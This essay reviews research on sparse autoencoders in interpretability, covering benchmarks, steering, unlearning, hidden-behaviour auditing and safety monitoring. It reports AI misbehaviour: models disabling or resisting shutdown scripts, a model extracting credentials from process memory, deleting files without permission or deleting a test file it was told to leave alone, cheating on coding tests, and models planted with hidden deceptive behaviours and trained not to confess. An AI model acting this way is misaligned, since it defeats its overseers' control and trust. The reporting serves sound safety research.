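In October 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had reported a small advantage for SAEs in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts related to biological weapons. The SAE classifier used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On artificial data, it did about as well as a classifier that used the raw activations, or slightly better. The advantage grew when they translated the prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or put them into computer encodings. On these altered prompts, the SAE classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. But on prompts written by people, raw activations were slightly better.

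This is the kind of generalisation that the "living room" latent lacked. The difference may come from the SAEs, since Anthropic trained this one mostly on biology text, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect it comes from the baseline. For the baseline, Anthropic also took the highest value of each raw coordinate across the prompt, which makes little sense because a single coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning. A better baseline is a probe that learns which tokens to use.

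Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their own tasks. SAE probes that looked only at the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Using each latent's highest activation in the prompt raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines included the better probe, which also reads the whole prompt. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading the whole prompt, not from the SAE. We don't know whether this also explains Anthropic's result, because Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have the biology data.

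Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat their work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They found that a classifier trained only on the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reproduce did about as well as one trained on the latents. But the latents had an advantage that a comparison of scores would miss. By looking at which latents the classifier relied on, the researchers found a weakness in the training data that let them fool both kinds of classifier. When they did the same search with raw activations, they found a much smaller weakness.

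Of these comparisons, the one on deception is closest to the original worry about dangerous models. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also tried using SAE probes to detect deception, and that linear probes did better.

### Changing a model instead of reading it

Templeton and colleagues made SAEs famous by steering Claude towards the Golden Gate Bridge, so steering might seem a fairer test than detection. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. The methods that learn from data got 144 examples per concept.

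For steering, another language model graded the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades. If the concept was baseball, a model that wrote fluently about baseball but ignored the user's question would get 2, 0 and 2, for an overall score of 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
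|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

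On detection, the SAEs scored poorly mostly because of their labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a latent instead of relying on its label, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. Since word counting can nearly solve the task, a high score on it is little evidence of what any method finds inside a model.

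Choosing latents with labelled examples didn't improve the SAE's steering, and prompting was more than five times as good as either version of the SAE. But the linear probe steered even worse than the SAE, since a direction that is good for recognising a concept can be bad for producing it. Simple methods therefore don't always beat SAEs, although the simplest direction, the difference between two averages, beat them at both recognising and producing concepts.

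Removing knowledge is another way of changing a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make small Gemma models forget hazardous biology without damaging the rest of their knowledge. To rule out lucky guesses, they tested the models only on multiple-choice questions that the models had originally answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. Setting the relevant latents to zero had no noticeable effect. The researchers had to force the latents to negative values whenever they became active, which pushes the activations outside their normal range.

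On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE method could remove about as many correct answers as RMU, an existing method that retrains some of the weights. It did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects, but seemingly less to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve a lot. RMU is also an imperfect baseline. After RMU, one of the models chose option A for 62% of the questions, up from 25%, which suggests that it had learned to avoid the right answer more than it had forgotten it.

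### Rematches

Defenders of SAEs soon replied that these teams had used the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to the input from latents that change the output. One latent in an early layer of Gemma responds strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up a little has no effect, and turning it up a lot makes the model repeat "school". Turning up a later-layer latent that promotes the word "hair" produces a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

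These are easy to tell apart. The researchers give the model a neutral opening such as "In my experience", turn up the latent, and check whether the words it is supposed to promote become more likely. They keep only the latents that pass. On the AxBench tasks for Gemma 2 9B, steering with these latents scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. LoRA had scored about 0.6 and prompting 1.07.

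This is a real improvement, but the comparison favours the SAEs. The new averages include only the latents that passed the check, while the other methods' scores cover every concept. In the researchers' own random sample, a threshold ten times lower already removed about 60% of latents. The method can't help a user who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent failed the check. Arad and colleagues also report that the score at layer 31 was already 0.387 without the check, so about three quarters of the improvement there must come from other differences between the two teams' experiments.

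A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active on posts with a particular tag. They kept the 50 best matches that passed several checks, including Arad and colleagues' test, and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several of the sites, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still usually less well than prompting.

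Prompting also scored higher than before, probably because "baseball" is an easier concept than many of the Gemma Scope labels. The old LoRA score comes from those harder labels, so LoRA might have done better than tie on the new ones. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels alone can't explain why the SAE nearly caught up with prompting on the grade for including the concept. But they don't recommend the method for products, and they describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

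Their approach also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary, and so do some later attempts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding latents that split up the same concept works better than taking only the highest-scoring ones. It identifies which latents belong together by their similarity to a probe's direction.

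The gap in steering has therefore narrowed, mainly because researchers got better at choosing latents. Evidence that better SAEs help is weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) disputes the earlier verdict on unlearning.

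### Who lost?

After these results, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority, and people argued about what the results showed. Marks thought the team had tested the wrong thing. Suppose an SAE separated Gemma's activations into all of its true concepts, and harmful intent depended a little on each of 40 of them. A probe limited to 20 latents would miss half of these concepts, while an ordinary linear probe could use all 40. The SAE probe would then do worse even though the SAE was perfect.

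He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. That might have been true, and he was glad somebody had checked, but he saw no strong reason to expect it. Smith and colleagues had already partly conceded this, writing that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution.

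Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that this experiment wasn't his only reason for changing his mind. He also cited failed attempts to use SAEs for several useful tasks, faults such as absorption, and the fact that the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find a use for them. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had done only slightly worse in the experiment, but the size of the gap suggested that they hadn't found the concepts that matter for an important task.

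Nanda and Marks were partly answering different questions. Nanda is right if we want to know whether to spend money on SAEs for detecting harmful requests, because then it hardly matters why they did worse than simpler methods. But Marks is right that comparing classifiers provides little evidence about whether latents match a model's own concepts. Experiments with known features, or with repeated training runs, provide much better evidence about that.

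Marks also thought the team blamed only SAEs for a result that was bad news for interpretability as a whole. He doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if someone uses it only to sort requests and never looks at the direction it has found. When such a probe beats an SAE, it suggests that the job didn't require understanding the model at all. He makes an exception for cases like the flawed datasets, where people read the passages that a probe scores highly, so one kind of interpretability has replaced another.

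That seems correct for classification, but it also weakens the case for SAEs. If simple methods are usually good enough across the field, then tools that need as much compute as SAEs are the hardest to justify.

### Nurses and professors

Marks thinks that in a fair test, a person reads the latents and decides which of them a classifier may use. He had helped to run such a test when he, Rager and colleagues introduced a method called SHIFT and tried it on short biographies of nurses and professors. In their training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. A probe trained on these biographies to recognise the profession was only 63% accurate on balanced data, because it had largely learned to recognise gender.

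To repair it, the researchers found the latents that most affected the probe's answers and read the texts that activated them. They then switched off 55 latents that seemed to be about gender instead of work. Accuracy rose to 88.5%. Some further training on the same biased data, which included no male nurses, raised it to 93%, matching a probe trained on balanced data.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later LessWrong post, describes a simpler method, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies and train an ordinary probe on what is left. This probe was 93.7% accurate, but it used an earlier layer than SHIFT had. At SHIFT's layer, the simpler method was only 86.5% accurate, though anyone using it could choose the better layer.

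The post also examines which latents mattered most. Ten of the 55 came from an SAE on the embeddings, before the model had computed anything. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst-affected group, such as male nurses. Switching off the other 45 gave 84% overall but 58.5% for the worst-affected group. So SHIFT succeeded largely by doing something close to deleting words.

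A commenter on the post points out that SHIFT worked as intended, which wasn't guaranteed, because the probe might have recovered the gender information from other latents. But the commenter adds that SHIFT didn't beat the baseline of deleting words, which casts doubt on that success. If SHIFT works only where deleting words also works, it will fail on the problems people want it for.

Marks says the result made him less confident, but he still thinks the idea behind SHIFT is sound. He mainly hopes interpretability will let people oversee what a model is thinking when no data can isolate it. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or it might tell them what it thinks they believe. If the people who checked the training data were always right, both habits would produce the same answers, so no labelled example would separate them. A linear probe would have nothing to learn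 from, and there would be no list of words to delete. Someone who could read the relevant latents might still be able to tell which habit the model had.

Another commenter doubted that this would come up often, because anyone willing to put so much work into interpretability could put the same work into creating better data. That is obviously true for the biographies, since biographies of male nurses could be added. It is less obvious for a model that knows more than its overseers, because the overseers would have to write examples of their own unnoticed mistakes. The post's author knew of no research that had used SHIFT to separate concepts like these, so Marks's best argument for SAEs was still untested.

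### Four defeats, one set of tools

How much several negative results should lower our confidence in SAEs depends on how independent the results are. Suppose SAEs start with a 50% chance of becoming important for safety. Suppose also that a method that will become important loses a test like these 60% of the time, and any other method loses 90% of the time. One loss then lowers the chance that SAEs will become important to 40%, and four independent losses lower it to about 16%.

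But the results on harmful intent, the 113 tasks, steering and unlearning were not independent. All four teams ran at least some of their experiments on Gemma models with Gemma Scope SAEs. A fault in those SAEs could have caused several of the poor results, which would then together be little more evidence against SAEs than a single result. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from a different team, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

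The field's youth is a weaker excuse than usual for SAEs losing to mature methods. By 2025, SAEs had received far more money and attention than linear probes, which researchers had used since at least 2016 without trying much to improve them. Several of the best baselines in these studies were also new, and researchers developed them while checking a claim about SAEs.

The timing also supports the selection claim. In February 2025, well over a year after the first papers on SAEs for language models, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task, and few in which they had succeeded. Most researchers had been working on reconstruction rather than testing SAEs on practical tasks. The DeepMind team then chose a task on which it expected SAEs to do well, and published the result when they didn't.

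Small groups of latents were nearly perfect on familiar requests and worse on unfamiliar ones. The gap was modest and comes from only one task, but it is important for the transfer claim because a monitor for dangerous models would have to work on unfamiliar data.

All these comparisons needed labelled examples, at least to score the results, and most also gave them to the baselines. The researchers therefore had to know what they were looking for, which is when a linear probe does best. The original promise of SAEs was to find things nobody had thought to label. To test that, one team could hide a flaw in a model and give several other teams the same amount of time to find it, some with an SAE and some without.

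## What sparse autoencoders have been good for

SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, steering models towards chosen topics and removing knowledge of biology. In all these tests, somebody had named the concept beforehand. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) think this explains the failures. They first argued in June 2025 that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on concepts people can already name, but are especially good for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. By this standard, the latent that exposed the stray question marks in DeepMind's data was a success.

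A concept can be "unknown" in this sense and still be familiar. A researcher who studies headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts how many people click. An SAE gives her a long list of concepts, and she can check which ones correlate with clicks.

SAEs can be expected to do better at discovering new concepts than at working with known ones, for two reasons. First, there are strong alternatives for known concepts, such as prompting and linear probes, but few of them can produce a list of new concepts. Second, mistakes matter less in discovery. If a latent for protests misses half the headlines about protests, a detector that relies on it will miss them too. But a researcher who got the idea from the latent can relabel every headline, by hand or with a language model, and test the idea without the latent.

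The second reason is good, but it applies only to wrong suggestions, not to concepts the SAE missed. Missing a few concepts hardly matters to someone who wants ideas about headlines, but it could matter a lot to a safety researcher looking for a model's one dangerous behavior.

The distinction could also be an excuse. Peng and colleagues drew it after SAEs had failed in studies that compared them with strong baselines, and several of the successes came from studies that made no such comparison. If SAEs are better at discovery, they should beat strong baselines at it.

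### Headlines, rhymes and proteins

The best evidence comes from Movva and colleagues' 2025 study of headlines and congressional speeches, which Peng and colleagues summarise. The team trained an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, picked the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks.

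The team compared the SAE with simpler methods: prompting a language model for hypotheses, sorting the texts into topics, counting short sequences of words, and running the same procedure without the SAE. The test was fair, and the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of these methods. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. But Movva is a lead author of both papers, and language models have since become much better at reading large collections of text, so the comparison with prompting needs repeating.

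The win depends only on the latents describing headlines well, not on whether they match anything a language model uses. The latents still have to pass a test on new data, because a long list always contains some that match by chance. If 1,000 latents have nothing to do with clicks, about 50 will still pass a test that lets through 5% by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes a similar method for economics, therefore pairs the search for hypotheses with a procedure for testing many of them at once.

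Biologists have used SAEs in much the same way. Adams and colleagues trained them on protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, and found latents that predict properties such as a protein's heat resistance. These findings are hypotheses about how a protein's structure determines what it does, and confirming them takes further work. Peng and colleagues mention no comparison with a simpler method.

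Their other main example is about language models themselves. Anthropic's researchers looked at a model's latents (from a transcoder-like tool, not an ordinary SAE) while it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, one latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit", the word that later ended the line, were active. The model had apparently planned the rhyme, and experiments that changed its activations supported this. A linear probe for "rabbit" could have tested the same idea, but a researcher would first have had to think of looking for that word at the end of the first line.

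### The auditing game

Finding a flaw that someone has hidden in a model is a more direct test for safety. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

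SAEs can help people find a problem that nobody has described to them. But four teams are too few to show how much the SAEs contributed, or whether the same people would have succeeded without them. Researchers can't rerun the game with those people, because they now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times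 for each model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58% with the best extra tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings, had the suspect model continue them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant, and gave the agent all the results. Two similar tools scored 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three uses the model's internals. SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

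SAEs did help in one case. Some models had learned to be sceptical of laws on AI whenever a user brought up specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then noticed the bias. SAEs are supposed to aid discovery in this way, but two of the simpler tools, which only prompt the model, led to success in 15 of the 16 runs.

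In another case, the agent failed to follow up a useful clue from the SAE. The hidden behaviour was writing programs that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A person, or a better agent than Haiku 4.5, might have identified the behaviour. The agent also saw only latents that were active on 50 general prompts, so it may not have seen any related to a behaviour that needs an unusual trigger.

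These are reasons not to treat AuditBench as conclusive about SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own. Still, SAEs did poorly in an experiment close to the one their defenders should want, with a hidden flaw, equal effort and a baseline.

### Spotting the difference between two models

When a company updates a model, users and outside testers may want to know what has changed, including changes that nobody thought to test for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an SAE to look for such differences. One of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 is more likely than a Qwen3 model to anticipate what users need or to offer to refine its answer.

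An SAE can be used to compare two models without access to their activations. A third model, with the SAE attached, reads both models' answers, and the researcher looks for latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a simpler one that has no SAE. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. Both methods used answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts, and the team tested the resulting hypotheses on another 500.

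| Models compared | Found by both | Clearer or only with a language model | Clearer or only with an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers; invented facts | Advice to pursue aggressive or rapid growth |
| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume that users are women | Shorter, poorer answers | Invented facts | Odd patterns at the end of texts |
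| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables in the newer version | The purpose of the tables | More mathematical notation |

Hypotheses from the two methods were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, and the language models that rated them found them about equally interesting. The SAE's hypotheses were more about details of the text. For example, one hypothesis from the simpler method was that the new Gemini version organises information in tables, while the SAE's was that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. Despite the SAE's reputation for discovery, only the simpler method showed that the retrained Qwen's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

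Neither method found that the retrained Gemma assumed its users were women. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, so no method that analyzes only the answers could have found it. An SAE on Gemma's own activations might have done better, but Kempf and colleagues didn't test that.

In the three discovery tests with a proper baseline, SAEs won on headlines, tied on differences between models and did poorly on hidden behaviours. This is better than their record on known concepts, so Peng and colleagues' distinction has some support, but SAEs did less well at discovery than it predicts. The main alternative for discovery is a language model that reads or prompts another model at scale, and this method improves with every generation of models.

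### The toxic persona

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is probably the best-known use of SAEs in safety research. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, after GPT-4o learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the model.

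The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using the version from before it was trained as an assistant. They then ran the SAE on the model before and after the bad training, using 44 prompts likely to elicit misbehaviour, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. They steered the model from before the bad training with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers while leaving the text coherent.

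The tenth-ranked latent had the strongest effect. It activated on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine were about sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

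Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training data, including villains. In their account, training the model on bad advice strengthens its imitation of villains, because villains would give such advice, and the model takes on the rest of their behaviour too. This explains why training on bad advice also changes the model's other behaviour, which had been surprising, and it gave the team a prediction they could test by steering.

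A method that needs less computation found much of the same thing. Soligo and colleagues, working with smaller models, subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to a good model also made it misbehave, and removing it from misaligned models made them better. Only the SAE supplied a name for what it found, because a difference between two averages doesn't come with a list of texts that explain it. But the idea of a persona also appeared in the written reasoning of another model, o3-mini, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it to give bad answers.

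They report making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. This is based on their experience of one project and they did not measure the difference, but it is believable. The SAE gave them a short list of readable candidates, and the four main latents still ranked in the top 100 when they used only the training data, without the prompts that elicit misbehaviour. However, simple differences in activations can also provide clues. Sheshadri and colleagues point to work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations before and after narrow training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

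The toxic persona latent might serve as an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests, which also scored 0% on the misalignment test. On other tests, this version was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

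But the team chose this latent after seeing models that were already misaligned, so it detects a known problem. A direction like Soligo and colleagues' could also detect it, and the obvious next experiment is to test which gives the earlier warning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was favourable, because they knew what the bad behaviour was, could reproduce it easily, and were comparing two models that differed by a short period of training. Correcting the model didn't require an SAE either, since further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

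The finding seems solid. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open models and again found latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models close to normal. When the team searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents, it kept finding stories about villains and domination, which fits OpenAI's explanation.

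### From two models to one

Ranking latents by how much their activation changes requires a good version of the model for comparison, and the latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) describes a method that avoids both problems.

The direct way to find out whether a latent contributed to a bad answer is to set its direction back to its usual level and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Doing this for two million latents would take far too long, so they estimate the result for each latent *i* from a single calculation:

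$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

Here *a* is the activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the latent's direction. The gradient *g* measures how the model's loss on the bad answer responds to small changes in the activation. If the activation's component along $d_i$ is 3 instead of the usual 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2, then δ is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Returning the component to normal should therefore raise the loss by about 0.4 and make the bad answer less likely. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which can be badly wrong for a large change.

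The researchers average δ over the prompt, subtract the same quantity for a good answer the same model gave to the same prompt, and steer with the 100 latents that have the largest differences. They tried this on a model that had learned to give false health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on one that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the latents affected the behaviour than when they chose latents by the change in activation.

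The same latent came first in both cases. It responded to heated political argument and promoted words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Turning it up produced the largest increases in both kinds of bad behaviour, 53% for misalignment and 40% for unwanted validation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature and find the overlap surprising.

Anything that makes a model's answers more extreme might raise its score on many tests for bad behaviour, even if the model normally misbehaves for other reasons. The attribution scores are some evidence against this, because they measure what was active when the model gave its bad answers. But the formula uses only the latents' directions, so the SAE's role is to supply two million directions to try. The researchers compared their selection with another way of selecting latents and with random latents. They again made no comparison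 with simpler methods, not even with the simplest direction, the difference between average activations for the bad and good answers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing credentials

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, shows how a company uses SAEs on a frontier model. During training, the researchers watched latents for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress. They flagged any transcript where the activity of one of these latents was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying transcripts.

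In one transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the computer for files on how its work would be scored. In another, a mistake in the training set-up had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a latent for guilt was active as it planned this. This monitoring falls partly on each side of Peng and colleagues' distinction, because Anthropic had chosen most of the concepts in advance but nobody had foreseen these episodes. The pipeline picked the latents using pairs of contrasting texts, which could also have been used to build a simple probe for each concept. Anthropic's account of the monitoring doesn't compare the latents with such probes, or report how many of the episodes Claude would have flagged just by reading the transcripts.

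The researchers also studied cases in which early versions of the model went much too far to complete a task. In one, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied that the model had managed before. The model then searched the system for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. During the search, latents for data leaks, "unsafe and risky code" and persisting after failure were active.

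Turning the "unsafe and risky code" latent either down or up made the model search memory less, so the latent doesn't simply drive the behaviour. With the latent turned down, the model no longer considered searching memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. With it turned up, the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. The account in Astral Codex Ten, in which blocking such latents made the model more aggressive, doesn't match this experiment. In some other situations, turning up a latent of this kind by a moderate amount made the bad action more common, and turning it up further led to refusals.

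Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is wrong, so a small increase in activation makes the action more salient, while a large one triggers the model's tendency to refuse. In support of this, the ten emotion directions most similar to the latent were all unpleasant and intense, such as disgust and rage. The explanation is plausible, but the refusals are much better evidence for it than these similarities, which were slight (a cosine of about 0.13).

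Simpler tools did better than SAEs at explaining why the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers steered the model with many SAE latents, and with emotion and personality directions, which come from contrasting activations on different texts. Only the emotion and personality directions reliably changed the behaviour. Making the model more "peaceful" or "relaxed" led to less deliberation and more destructive actions, while making it more "cautious" or "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. For some other kinds of bad behaviour, the researchers found the likely cause by searching the training data for key phrases or commands.

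The SAE also missed a possible reason why the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. During the deletion, an activation verbalizer (a language model trained to describe activations in plain text) repeatedly mentioned grading, but no SAE latent for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. Latents for knowingly breaking rules were active, so someone looking only at the SAE would still have had a reason to investigate, but would probably have formed a different idea of why the model deleted the file.

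In safety research, SAEs have been most useful as a source of ideas about where to look and what might be going on, which researchers then need another method to test. "Unsafe and risky code" was a good description of the texts that activated the latent, but nobody could have told from that description that turning the latent up would make the model refuse.

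## Why research groups changed course, and what the investment bought

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. In the same post, Smith and colleagues described the team's failed attempt to detect harmful requests, but wrote that this result alone did not justify the change. They also took into account other teams' failures, each of which was weak evidence by itself because nobody knew which tasks would suit SAEs best.

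The team still recommended SAEs for exploring mysterious failures in a model, and did not promise to give them up. It might return to them if somebody made progress on their main faults, since fundamental flaws are hard to tell from fixable ones. The team advised other researchers to study those faults and spend less time improving reconstruction. It also speculated that the field had "somewhat" over-invested in SAEs. The team thought so much work on them made sense mainly if they were going to transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely.

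Two months later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote in the newsletter version of *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that DeepMind was lowering the priority of mechanistic interpretability itself. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly mentions only SAEs.

### From complete explanations to proxy tasks

The team did make the larger change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it gave up ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse engineer a model almost completely, for pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever method works to solve particular safety problems.

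Under the new approach, a project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would directly help make advanced AI safe, such as catching a model that schemes against its developers. Researchers can't test this on future models yet, so they choose a proxy task they can measure on current ones, such as discovering a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. A proxy is good if success would make them more confident of reaching the North Star. Reconstruction error fails this test because the team could not say how low it had to be, or what anyone could do with an SAE whose error was slightly lower.

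The researchers illustrate the value of easy methods with an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had the model solve maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when they had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation was really confusion, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did all this without examining the model's activations. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resist shutdown even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

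Under the new approach, researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. It also prefers to explore in settings that resemble future systems. It doesn't count toy models or very small language models among these, so projects on them need a more convincing argument for why they matter. Yet the team names superposition, the subject of the best-known toy models, as an example of what might stay relevant if future AI is very different.

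Anthropic changed its priorities a year later, more because of new demands than failed tests. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but he also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents need explaining, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. It continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

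SAEs also remain in use at Anthropic. In its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson called them "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant. But neither company's team now aims mainly for the complete explanation that SAEs were supposed to make possible.

### "This is a number"

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, nearly concedes that the selection claim holds for measures of success. Nanda (2025) recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that in early 2024 the team had only mediocre ways to judge an SAE, "but this is a number and we can try to do better on this". He doesn't think he learned much in those six months. His team also wrote that its choice of measures was a significant tactical error.

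The DeepMind team started working on SAEs hoping they would provide an understandable description of any activation, which would have made much of the field's other work far easier. Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that Anthropic was concentrating on superposition because other goals depended on overcoming it. These researchers were working on what they believed was the main obstacle. They may have been wrong about that, but people looking for easy work would hardly have chosen this problem.

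SAEs also attracted researchers for reasons that had little to do with ease. The DeepMind researchers see a strong bias in their field, and in themselves, towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques. agarriga attributes much of SAEs' popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the many enthusiastic young researchers he mentored. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration added to the excitement. Marks had always treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering, and realised only while arguing about the DeepMind results that many colleagues had valued them as a step towards enumerative safety.

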